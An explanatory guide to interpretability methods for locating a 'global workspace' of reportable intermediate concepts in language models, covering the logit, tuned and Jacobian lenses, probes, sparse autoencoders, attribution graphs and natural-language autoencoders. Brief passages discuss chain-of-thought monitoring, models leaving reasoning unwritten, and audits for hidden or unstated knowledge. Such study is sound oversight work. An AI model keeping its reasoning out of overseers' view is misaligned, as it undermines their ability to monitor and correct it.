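# How to find and test a workspace for plans and intermediate ideas inside a large language model

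## What is being looked for, and what would count as finding it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The natural way to reach the answer is to go from webs to spiders, then from spiders to eight legs. A model that does this needs some internal representation of "spider" between the two steps. The aim is to find where that representation is while the model computes "8", and whether other unstated ideas take the same form.

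In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models maintain a small set of internal representations that they can put into words, hold on request and reason with, while most of their computation does not use these representations. The team calls this set a workspace, a term from neuroscience. Most of the experiments use Anthropic's own closed models, which outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic invited several outside experts to respond, and their essays are collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

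### How a model carries an idea

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, that researchers call the residual stream. At the start this vector encodes little more than which token stands there. It then goes through a stack of layers, and each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

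new vector = old vector + what the layer computed

After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to predict the next token.

The model computes with attention, which brings information from earlier positions to later ones, and then with a small feedforward network, which works on each position separately. In the spider prompt, the model makes its prediction at the final "is", but the clue about webs comes earlier, so attention has to carry information forward. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in his commentary that the residual stream is a bottleneck between layers, because the intermediate results of any calculation that takes several steps in sequence have to pass through these vectors.

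Researchers usually work on the assumption that an idea such as "spider" corresponds to a direction, a pattern across all the numbers in the list, so it need not have a number of its own. They call this direction a concept vector. To check how strongly an activation (the vector at one position and layer) carries the idea, they measure how far it extends along that direction. To insert the idea, they add a multiple of the concept vector to the activation.

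A vector of *d* numbers has space for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but a model has to represent many more concepts than that. It can do so by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in *d* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*d*, which is 0.01 when *d* is 10,000. If *k* concepts are active at equal strength, a reading of any one of them also picks up interference from the rest, totaling around √(*k*/*d*). Against a signal of 1, the interference is about 0.05 with 25 active concepts, which does no harm, but about 0.7 with 5,000, which makes the reading close to useless. (The directions in a real model are not random, so these figures only illustrate the principle.) Researchers call this packing superposition, and it works as long as few concepts are active at any moment. Because there are more directions than dimensions, many different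 sums of concept vectors give exactly the same total, so nobody can list the concepts "in" an activation without a rule for choosing among those sums.

None of this guarantees that different parts of a model use the same direction for "spider". Nanda uses the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to explain why they might. Earlier studies of factual recall found that a model looks up "basketball" at the token "Jordan", along with other facts such as "Chicago", before the text indicates that a sport is needed. Later positions then retrieve the relevant fact. Many players' names lead to "basketball", and many later computations might use it, so a common direction is efficient. Nanda sees less reason for one when a single circuit produces a concept and a single other circuit reads it. This is an argument about what training would favour, and experiments are needed to show that training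 actually produced common directions.

### Present, used, and available

Three claims about "spider" are easy to confuse: that the information is present in an activation, that the model uses it, and that the model holds it in a form many computations can use.

Researchers can easily show that a model's activations contain information about a concept. They train a probe, a small classifier that detects the concept from the activations, and if it succeeds, the information is present. But as Gurnee and colleagues note, a probe may recover information that the model encodes but never uses.

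To show that a model uses a representation, one has to change it, leave everything else alone, and see whether the output changes. Anthropic's short account of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares a representation that is present but unused to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. An experiment in the Gurnee paper shows that a word can appear in a readout whether or not the task depends on it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task involving short Spanish passages, and "Spanish" appeared in their measuring tool's readout at similar rates in all four. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When asked for the language, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent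 Spanish, and it still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

Availability must also be tested, because a model can use a piece of information in one narrow routine and nowhere else. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with a fixed line width, it breaks the lines at about the right column, which requires some running count of characters. Gurnee and colleagues found no numbers in the readout during this task, and an edit that changed every count in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When they asked the model how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same edit changed the answer. They interpret this to mean that the count exists in both cases, but is in a form other computations can use only when the model is asked about it. The lack of numbers in the readout is weaker evidence than the failed edit, because the tool can identify only concepts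 with single-token names and could miss a count held in another format. The edit is also limited, since it can change only representations the tool can detect.

A workspace, then, has to consist of information that is available in this sense.

### Global workspace theory

In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain is a collection of specialised processors, for vision, language, movement and so on, which work quickly, in parallel and largely in isolation. On his account, a piece of information becomes conscious when the brain selects it and broadcasts it to all the processors, so that they can work together on a new task. From the late 1990s the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version of this theory in which neurons with long-range connections amplify one representation and share it across the cortex. These neurons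 are densest in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex.

Dehaene and Naccache describe two signatures that experimenters look for. The first is ignition, in which brain activity either jumps to a sustained, widespread state or dies away roughly 250 milliseconds after a stimulus. A stimulus exactly at the threshold produces the jump on some trials and not on others. The second is limited capacity, which is why people absorbed in one task can fail to see somebody in a gorilla suit walk past.

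A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has no obviously separate processors, and no signal loops back within a single pass through the layers. So Gurnee and colleagues look for the functions that the theory assigns to workspace contents, without claiming that a language model reproduces the brain's arrangement. A model could plausibly benefit from something that serves these functions, because a common format would let one computation write an intermediate result once and many others read it. Some invited commentators doubt that the full theory applies, even where they accept that a set of specially accessible representations exists.

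### The five criteria

Gurnee and colleagues call a subset of a model's representations workspace-like if the model can report it, control it on request, reason with it and use it flexibly, and if most other processing does not rely on it. They started with reportability, building a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, that finds directions disposing a model to say a given word now or later. They then tested whether those directions had the other four properties. They call the set of activations that a few of these directions can build the J-space. It is a measured approximation to the workspace, and it could miss parts of the workspace or include things that do not belong there.

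Because of this procedure, report is the criterion that proves least, since a tool that looks for directions leading to words will find them. The test could still fail in informative ways. If a researcher replaced the model's silent choice of "soccer" with "rugby" and the model still named soccer, the representation would record the choice without causing the report. If adding a concept made the model say the word at every opportunity, the representation would be promoting the word in general, which isn't evidence that the model can report the concept when asked. And if the rest of the activation, outside the J-space, could drive the report just as well, the J-space would have no special role in it.

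Control on request means that an instruction can bring a concept into the workspace and keep it there while the model does something else, such as copying an unrelated sentence. The criterion fails if the concept shows up equally often without the instruction, or if "think about oranges" and "ignore oranges" have the same effect. A subtler possibility is that the concept may appear merely because the prompt mentions oranges. This explanation has some support, since Gurnee and colleagues report that a bare mention can prime a concept almost as strongly as an explicit instruction to focus on it.

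For reasoning, the model has to use the unspoken intermediate step to reach its answer. Suppose it infers "spider" without writing the word, then answers 8 when asked for the number of legs. If replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model left the answer at 8, the model wasn't using that representation to get the answer. In the actual test, the answer changed to 6. That is not quite enough evidence, because the direction for "spider" might also contain a little of "8", in which case the edit would have changed the answer directly rather than through the inference.

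Flexible use requires one representation to serve many operations. In Anthropic's example, the same swap of "France" for "China" under questions about the capital, language, continent and currency should change all four answers to match. If the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would change at most one answer. Across sixteen such operations on countries, months, animals and number words, the basic swap made the matching answer the model's top choice in 76 of 192 trials. Failures clustered where the original concept had been only faintly present in the readout, and number words did worst. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them. The criteria don't specify what success rate would be enough.

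The last criterion, selectivity, fails if deleting the J-space ruins everything, including grammar, which would make it a general substrate for computation, or if deleting it harms nothing, which would mean it has no function. If the J-space is a workspace, deleting it should harm tasks that need flexible inference, do little harm to routine ones, and do more harm than comparable edits along random directions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as a working definition of "automatic" processing in a language model. Using that definition here would make the test circular, because any task that survived the deletion would count as automatic and no result could contradict selectivity. The prediction is testable only if researchers sort the tasks beforehand, and the team concedes that it cannot yet say in advance which way the result will go for an arbitrary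 task.

All five criteria also have to hold for the *same* representations. If one set of directions governed what a model reports and an unrelated set governed its silent reasoning, each criterion might be met by one set or the other, but the model would still have no workspace.

### Access and experience

In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two meanings of "consciousness". Access consciousness is functional and means that information is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in a given state. Block worried that experimenters who relied on people's reports were measuring access and calling it experience, even though someone might have an experience too brief to remember and report.

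The five criteria concern only access, so language models can be tested against them without settling how access relates to experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is the same as having it enter the global workspace, so on their view evidence of a workspace bears directly on whether a model has experience. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness and moral status in AI systems, see evidence of access in Gurnee and colleagues' results but remain highly uncertain about experience. This is partly because global workspace theory was developed by comparing conscious with unconscious states in humans, and may leave out background conditions that every human brain meets.

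### Silent steps and written steps

Many models also write out intermediate steps as text, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. The workspace meant here is in the model's activations during the pass through the layers that produces each token, whether or not that token is part of a chain of thought.

Computing within one pass and computing by writing tokens have different limits. One pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can happen in sequence. A model gets a fresh pass each time it writes a token and reads it back, and it can repeat this as many times as needed, but each token carries little information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the residual stream at one position holds thousands of numbers. Attention reduces this difference, since later positions can also retrieve internal vectors from earlier ones.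 Gurnee and colleagues allow that writing and rereading tokens may be one of the ways a model computes with its workspace.

They also have evidence that written working can substitute for the J-space. When they deleted the most active J-space contents from Sonnet 4.5, its performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, held up substantially better if the model wrote out its working than if it had to answer at once. They conclude that the written text stored information the J-space would otherwise have had to hold. That is plausible, although writing out the working also breaks a problem into easier predictions, which might make the model's performance more robust to almost any damage.

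A person supervising a model can read its chain of thought but needs a tool to read its activations. Nanda considers written reasoning very useful for monitoring at present, because hard problems take more sequential steps than a model can do in one forward pass, so it has to write down intermediate results. As models become able to do more in a single pass, they could leave more of the important steps unwritten.

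### The order of work

To search for a workspace, a researcher first chooses a tool that turns activations into something readable and computes it for the model in question. The researcher then needs a rule for splitting an activation into the part the tool accounts for and the remainder, because otherwise it is unclear which part caused the effect of a successful edit. The third step is to find the right layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives mostly noise over roughly the first third of the depth, and in the last few layers it shows little except the next token. The layers in between, from about 38% to 92% of the depth, are the workspace layers. It makes sense to test the functions only after these three steps, one at a time, against the results that would count as failure.

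## Tools for reading what a model represents internally

Searching for a workspace requires a tool that can reveal ideas researchers didn't think to look for. Ideally, it would also show whether the model uses an idea or merely contains it. Few available tools do both, so after reading a representation, researchers usually have to edit it to test whether the model uses it.

### The logit lens

The simplest tool is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020. It relies on the fact that every layer adds to the residual stream, so the last vector is the vector at any earlier layer ℓ plus whatever the later layers contribute:

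final vector = h_ℓ + later updates

The logit lens ignores the later updates. It applies the unembedding W_U directly to h_ℓ, after the same rescaling ("norm") that the model performs before its own prediction:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

The softmax turns the resulting scores, called logits, into probabilities. Anyone with the model's weights can do this without training anything or collecting labelled examples.

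*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives a small example using Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Around layer 15, the top tokens were fillers such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29.

The fillers illustrate the logit lens's usual failure. Later layers change which directions represent which ideas, as well as adding facts. If "spider" lies along one direction at layer 10 and another at the final layer, applying the unembedding at layer 10 measures the wrong direction and returns noise. An uninformative early readout therefore doesn't show that the idea is absent. The Jacobian lens, which corrects for this change of direction, showed "spiders" at layer 21 on the same prompt. Gurnee and colleagues still found that the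 logit lens captures much of the same workspace-like structure, though less reliably, especially in earlier layers.

A second limit is that the lens can only identify ideas by single tokens, and many ideas take several tokens to write. Researchers sometimes track just the first token of a name, but then they can't tell "United Kingdom" from "United States".

### Unspoken intermediates in the logit lens

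The logit lens gave an early sign of something like a workspace in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). They studied two-hop prompts, such as one asking for the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia. The unwritten intermediate is association football, and the answer is England. They used LLaMA-2-7B and OpenAlpaca-3B, both small by current standards, and scored each name by the average probability of its tokens. At the last token of the question, the intermediate's probability peaked in LLaMA-2-7B's middle layers and then fell, while the answer's probability peaked in later layers.

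That much shows only presence. To test for use, the team edited the activation so that the intermediate's tokens would get the lowest score in the vocabulary while all other tokens kept theirs. With v for the lens's scores before the edit, v* for the desired scores, and W⁺ for the pseudoinverse that converts a change in scores back into a change in the activation, the edit is:

h* = h + (v* − v) · W⁺

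Edits at layers 15 to 20 lowered the probability of the right answer in both models. The same edit on randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect at any layer.

This is decent evidence that the model uses the intermediate, but the random-token control leaves a gap. LLaMA-2-7B has 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 numbers in each activation, so in general an edit can't lower a few tokens' scores without changing others. Lowering the score for "football" may also slightly lower the score for "England", an overlap that random tokens would not share. A better control would lower the score for a word that is related to England but plays no part in the question. The edit also only removed the intermediate and made the right answer less likely, although Gurnee and colleagues describe this work as redirecting the model's answer. Redirection, as in the swap of "spider" for "ant", would be stronger evidence.

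Readouts can also help explain why a model fails at two-hop questions. In a sample of 200 two-hop examples, Li and colleagues classed 36% as cases where LLaMA-2-7B gave the intermediate answer instead of the final one, for instance answering "France" when asked for the head of state of an artist's country. In another 12% the model took a shortcut, such as answering "Italy" when asked for Chinaglia's sport because Chinaglia was Italian. In the examples the team inspected, the intermediate answer was missing from the readout, weaker than in a direct question, or present only at the last layer, too late for the model to use.

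The team then changed the weights of one attention module in the middle layers so that its output for a two-hop question matched its output when the second question was asked directly. After the edit, LLaMA-2-7B ranked the right answer above its original wrong one in 87.5% of cases, up from 59.5%. The edit also partly helped with other questions about the same intermediate. For example, after a correction about the nationality of the creator of the fictional detective C. Auguste Dupin, the model changed its answer about where that creator died from Paris to Baltimore. On average, though, the right answer's probability rose by about 1,700% on the edited question and by only 127% on questions that shared just its first step. This is only weak evidence that one representation serves several operations.

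Later work used the lens in a similar way but didn't always add an edit. *CryptoX* (2025) used the logit lens to track sets of words across the layers. One set peaked twice, the second time near the output together with another set. The paper hypothesises that models gather the answers to subtasks before giving the final answer. The curves fit this hypothesis, but they can't show that the second peak depends on the first.

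Gurnee and colleagues also point to Wendler and colleagues, who decoded an English-aligned intermediate while a model processed text in other languages. Like "spider", such an intermediate would be neither the input nor the output. But a readout of English words doesn't show that the model works in English, because a language-neutral concept would produce the same readout if its direction happened to lie closest to an English token.

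### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to repair the early layers by learning a translation for each one:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the offset b_ℓ so that the readout at layer ℓ matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This requires a training run for each model but no human labels. The readout is again a ranked list of tokens.

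The tuned lens's training objective suits someone who wants to know early what the model will eventually output, but it is poor for finding intermediates. On the spider prompt, the training target is a distribution with "8" as the top token, so training doesn't reward a translation for showing "spider", a word the model isn't about to write. If the activation already contains clues to the answer, training favours a map that turns those clues into the answer. Gurnee and colleagues report that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output on prompts with unspoken steps, and they find it less useful than the plain logit lens for inspecting those steps. Its readout is also correlational, because the map learns what tends to accompany a given output, not what causes it.

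### Linear probes

With a linear probe the researcher chooses the concept first. They collect activations from texts where the concept applies and texts where it doesn't, then fit a weight vector w and an offset b so that

probability of the concept = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting takes little computing, and the concept need not have a one-word name. But someone has to supply the labels, and each probe answers only the question for which its designer built it, so probes are a bad way to discover what is in an activation. Some researchers skip the fitting and subtract the average activation of one group of texts from that of the other. They can then add the resulting direction to an activation as an edit, although it may mix in anything else that differed between the groups.

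Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, produced an unusually clean case of the danger noted earlier, that a probe can find information the model doesn't use. They gave Qwen3-32B, an open model, 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters, with four sentences per character hinting at one of fifteen traits. They read the residual stream at the full stop of each sentence, at layer 45 of 64. An ordinary probe assumes that "tall" looks the same wherever it occurs. Theirs trained four classifiers W₁ to W₄ side by side, along with weights α that select among them for each character and position:

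prediction = softmax(α₁W₁h + α₂W₂h + α₃W₃h + α₄W₄h)

The probe recovered a character's trait almost perfectly from that character's own sentences. A second probe did well at recovering the same trait from the next character's sentences, though its weights barely correlated with the first probe's (r = 0.11). The model therefore keeps a second copy of each trait, in a different format, on the next character's tokens.

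To see what each copy does, the researchers ran 200 trials per test with short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." They copied activations from a run in which Alice had a trait into a run in which she did not, then asked the model whether anyone in the list had that trait. Copying the activations from Alice's own tokens pushed the model towards "yes". Copying those from Bob's tokens, which carry the second copy of Alice's trait, had almost no effect. The result was the same when the model had to name the tall character.

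The model does use the second copy, though. It used Bob's tokens to work out who came after Alice. When the researchers added a direction there that meant "the previous character is uncool", the model became more likely to report that neighbouring characters clashed. In the terms set out earlier, the information is present and used but not generally available. Gurnee and colleagues see a parallel with their own finding that models can report information only when it is in the J-space.

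The model may have ignored the second copy because it could consult the first, so this result is weak evidence about whether it *could* have used the second. Bogdan and Lindsey partly address this with the text "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", which pressures a model to attach two people to one word. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance at saying who prepared what, while most of the tested models were nearly perfect once each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly got the difficult version right. Newer models may therefore have more flexible storage, and the limit in Qwen3-32B may not apply to them.

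### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds concepts without a list of them. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with most of the strengths f equal to zero

Training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many directions at once. Many different sums of directions would give the same activation, and the second penalty favours those that use fewer directions. The directions, which researchers call features, can represent things with no convenient name, such as a grammatical role or a position in a line.

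SAE features come without labels, so a researcher or a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls this the slowest and least reliable stage. A label passes if it predicts where the feature will be active in new text, but it may still fail on a different kind of text. Training the dictionary is also expensive. *J-Space* notes that even the team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, describes the cost of a comprehensive set as a barrier for groups outside large laboratories.

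An active feature shows that a concept is present, but a researcher has to remove or strengthen the feature to learn whether the model uses it. An SAE also doesn't show which features are widely available within the model, which makes it harder to find a workspace. Its dictionary lists a feature for "spider" in the same way as one that keeps track of punctuation.

Attribution graphs go some way towards showing use. They take the features active on one prompt and estimate how much each contributed to the others and to the output. To a first approximation, the strength of a link is

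link = activity of the earlier feature × effect on the later feature of a small change in the earlier one

For the spider prompt, such a graph could show a path from features for webs, through a feature for spiders, to the output "8". Anthropic used these graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to trace hidden multi-step reasoning and planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The links are estimates, and researchers still have to confirm them with an edit. The method usually holds attention fixed at the pattern it took on that prompt, so it can show what attention carried forward but not why the model attended there. A graph also inherits any mistakes in the dictionary and its labels. Finally, a graph describes only one computation. If "spider" leads to "8" in a graph, that doesn't show whether the model could use the same representation to answer a question about webs or venom, and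 a workspace claim depends on that.

### Descriptions in free text

A list of tokens can contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they relate. Several methods produce sentences instead.

The method that takes the least work is to have the model describe its own activation. A researcher copies the activation into a placeholder in another prompt, written so that the model will explain what the placeholder contains, and lets the model continue. This needs no training, but it depends on the prompt's wording and on whether the model can interpret a vector that would not normally appear there.

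Another approach is to train a model to answer questions about activations, using examples with known answers. A researcher can then directly ask, "Is the model thinking of an animal?" Building the training set takes effort, and when a question is unlike those in the set, the trained model may give an answer that would usually be true instead of one based on the activations.

Natural-language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, describe activations without needing questions. Each consists of two modified copies of the model under study. A verbalizer turns an activation from a chosen layer into an English description, and a reconstructor turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* reports that starting from exact copies made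 training unstable, so developers first train both parts on activations paired with Claude-written summaries of the preceding text.

That starting point matters when using the descriptions as evidence. An activation depends on the preceding text, so a good summary of that text may be enough to reconstruct most of the activation. The description "a question about the legs of a web-spinning animal" might score well whether or not the model has inferred "spider". The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so if it writes "spider", it may have inferred that itself from traces of the question in the activation, even if the model under study had not done so at that layer.

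Gurnee and colleagues warn of this kind of confabulation in all the free-text methods, though they are not neutral, since they developed a competing tool. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests the problem more directly. Its auditing tasks check whether the descriptions reveal knowledge the model has not stated, a hint that misled it, or something it made up without saying so. Bazzani and Mossing also extended the method to use several layers and positions at once, handle long transcripts better and make fewer false claims, which improved results on their tests. Performance on every test rose early in training, but longer training could make some of the auditing results worse. A developer who judged progress only by how well the vectors were rebuilt could therefore train past the most useful point.

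A free-text description of what a model represents does not by itself show that the model uses that information. It works best as a source of hypotheses, which a researcher can test by editing the original model.

### Measuring integration without reading content

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked for a workspace-like region without decoding any ideas at all. They measured synergy, which is information that two sources carry jointly and neither carries alone. If two people each hold a random bit and the question is whether the bits match, neither knows anything about the answer, but together they know it exactly. For two sources and a target, the full account is:

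total information = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic

The team had models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 families write 100-token responses to prompts in six categories, from grammar correction to abstract reasoning. At each token, they recorded the output size of every attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. For DeepSeek, they used expert modules instead. They then estimated how much synergy and redundancy persisted between each pair of units from one token to the next, and ranked the units by the difference between synergy and redundancy.

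In every model family, the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and the early and late layers were mostly redundant. In Pythia-1B, a model with public training checkpoints, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. Switching off heads in order of synergy changed the models' predictions more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also lowered scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, more than adding it to random or redundant heads.

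The clearest numbers come from an experiment in which the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning, updating only half of its attention heads, with five runs per condition. Updating the synergistic half beat updating a random half by about 1.4 standard deviations and updating the redundant half by about 5. When the model learned from worked solutions instead, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

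The location roughly matches the middle layers where Gurnee and colleagues find the J-space. But the measurement uses only the size of each head's output and discards its direction, which carries the concept. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. They also left out the feedforward networks. Because the random heads came from the whole model, the damage may partly reflect how much middle layers matter in general. Random heads from the same layers would have been a fairer comparison. The study makes the middle layers a sensible place to look, but finding "spider" there requires one of the reading tools.

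### The tools side by side

| Tool | Cost | What it can name | Present or used? | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Almost none | Single tokens | Present; use needs an edit | Noise in early layers |
| Tuned lens | One training run per model | Single tokens | Present, by correlation | Shows the final answer in place of the intermediate |
| Linear probe | Little computing, but labelled examples for each concept | Whatever the researcher chose beforehand | Present | Finds information the model never uses |
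| Sparse autoencoder | Expensive training, then labelling | Features of many kinds, including ones with no short name | Present; use needs an edit | Labels that fail on new kinds of text |
| Attribution graph | A trained dictionary plus an analysis of each prompt | Labelled features and the links between them | Estimates use on one prompt; an edit has to confirm it | Mistakes inherited from the dictionary; attention left unexplained |
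| Patching into a prompt | No training | Phrases and sentences | Suggests presence | Plausible text with no basis in the activation |
| Trained question-answerer | Training on questions with known answers | Answers to the researcher's questions | Suggests presence | Likely-sounding answers to unfamiliar questions |
| Natural-language autoencoder | Training two modified copies of the model | Open-ended descriptions | Suggests presence | Invented claims; summaries of the prompt that pass for the model's reasoning |

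## Computing the Jacobian lens

Like the tuned lens, the J-lens corrects for how directions change between layers. Gurnee and colleagues compute it by measuring how small changes at one layer and position affect the model's outputs from that position onwards, then averaging those effects over many texts. Unlike the tuned lens, it isn't trained to predict the output.

### From a Jacobian to a readout

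Suppose a researcher slightly increases one number in the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The remaining layers process the altered vector, so the final vector at that position changes. Attention also carries the change forward, so the final vectors at later positions can change too. If the increase is small enough, these effects are proportional to it. The Jacobian is the matrix of those proportions:

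∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The entry in row i and column j gives the change in number i of the final vector at position t′ per unit of change in number j of the vector at layer ℓ and position t. Every prompt, layer and pair of positions has its own Jacobian. The J-lens uses one average for each layer:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

E stands for the average over source positions t, over target positions t′ from t onwards, and over prompts. To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by J_ℓ and then applies the model's own last steps:

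lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The rows of W_U J_ℓ are the lens vectors, one for each token.

Averaging the Jacobian over many texts reduces prompt-specific effects, which a single prompt's Jacobian mixes with a direction's more general effect on the output. For example, strengthening "spider" makes the model more likely to output "8" in a question about legs and "web" in a question about what the animal builds. If the same direction also makes the model somewhat more likely to output "spider" in many kinds of text, that effect remains after averaging, while the effects on "8" and "web" shrink. However, "web" will keep some of its score if spiders and webs occur together throughout the corpus.

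### A worked example

Take a model whose vectors hold only two numbers, and leave out the normalisation for now. Two prompts have these Jacobians:

[[0, 2], [1, 0]] and [[0, 2], [−1, 0]]

In both prompts, a small increase in the second number of the earlier vector raises the first number of the final vector by twice as much. Increasing the first number of the earlier vector raises the second number of the final vector in one prompt and lowers it by the same amount in the other. These effects cancel in the mean, which is [[0, 2], [0, 0]].

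Now take the activation h = (1, 1). Multiplying it by the mean Jacobian gives (2, 0), and multiplying that by each token's row of the unembedding gives the J-lens scores in the last column:

| Token | Unembedding row | Logit lens | First prompt's Jacobian | Second prompt's Jacobian | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spider | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| web | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| leg | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

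The logit lens can't separate the three words, but the J-lens ranks "spider" first. The J-lens vector for "spider" is (0, 2), so it reads the idea from the second number of the activation. The logit lens reads the first number, where the idea appears only after the later layers have acted.

In the same example, the first number of the activation affects the output in both prompts, but averaging leaves it with no weight in the J-lens. An activation of (1, 0) would therefore score 0 for every word. The readout can miss information that the model uses constantly if that information pushes the output in different directions in different contexts.

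Putting the normalisation back creates another way to misread the result. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, write out the score of a token w before the softmax as

score(w) = ⟨J_ℓᵀ Γᵀ u_w, h_ℓ⟩ / r(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

where u_w is the token's row of the unembedding, Γ holds the learned gains that the normalisation applies to each number, and r measures the overall size of J_ℓ h_ℓ. All tokens share the same r, so it doesn't affect their order, but dividing by it removes information about strength. In the example, the activation (1, 0.001) gives J_ℓ h = (0.002, 0), which the normalisation rescales to the same vector as (2, 0). Both activations produce the same readout, although one contains a thousand times less of what the lens counts as "spider". A researcher who needs to know how strongly a concept is present has to use the inner product with its lens vector,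 without dividing by r.

### The procedure and its cost

Gurnee and colleagues use 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to the data used for pretraining. For each sequence, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model forward and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Pick one number in the final vector, add up its values over all positions, and use backpropagation to find how that sum responds to each stored activation. One backward pass does this for every layer and source position.
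3. Average the result over source positions to get one row of the sequence's matrix for each layer.
4. Repeat for every other number in the final vector.

Averaging the matrices over all sequences gives one square matrix per layer. The method doesn't require labeled examples or training a second network, and each later readout takes one extra matrix multiplication.

Fitting a lens to a model with 4,096 numbers per vector takes 4,096 backward passes for each sequence, though a computer can run them in batches. *jspace-lenses*, a page of downloadable lenses, reports that fitting one to a DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion parameters and 2,048 numbers per vector took about nine minutes per prompt on a laptop, or one night for 40 prompts. *The Jacobian lens* reports about 11 hours for 100 prompts on the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B. A separate collection, also called *jspace-lenses*, reduces the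 computation for Llama-3.1-8B by using 32 random combinations of the output numbers instead of a pass for each of its 4,096 dimensions. This estimate adds random error, which averaging over 1,000 prompts should reduce.

The formula averages over target positions, but step 2 of the published pseudocode sums over them. If the formula gives every pair of positions equal weight, the sum is larger by a constant factor (64.5 for sequences of 128 tokens), which the normalisation removes. If the formula instead averages over the targets of each source position first, the two versions give different matrices. The first token can affect 128 final vectors and the last can affect only one, so summing gives early source positions much more weight. People who reimplement the lens should state which version they used.

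Gurnee and colleagues varied the corpus from 1 to 1,000 prompts and found that 10 were enough to beat both older lenses on Sonnet 4.5, with modest gains after that. This may be partly because each 128-token sequence contains 8,256 pairs of source and target positions. Ten sequences therefore give an average over more than 80,000 Jacobians, although Jacobians from the same text are far from independent. Leaving out the first few tokens of each sequence, or positions where the next token was punctuation, did not meaningfully improve the results.

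### Choices within the recipe

The formula refers to the final layer, but the default lens for Sonnet 4.5 stops one layer earlier. Gurnee and colleagues found that including the final layer sometimes added meaningless tokens to the readout. They suggest this layer mostly refines the next-token prediction and holds less of the text's meaning.

Another choice is whether to freeze the attention pattern when computing the Jacobian. Changing an activation can alter both what later positions copy from it and which positions they attend to. The standard Jacobian includes both effects, while the frozen-attention variant includes only changes in the copied content.

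What the lens measures also depends on the target positions, which by default include both the present position (t′ = t) and future ones (t′ > t). A lens restricted to the present position measures how the activation affects the token the model is about to produce, much as the logit lens does. Using only future positions is closer to the idea of a workspace, because the lens then measures what the activation makes available to the rest of the text.

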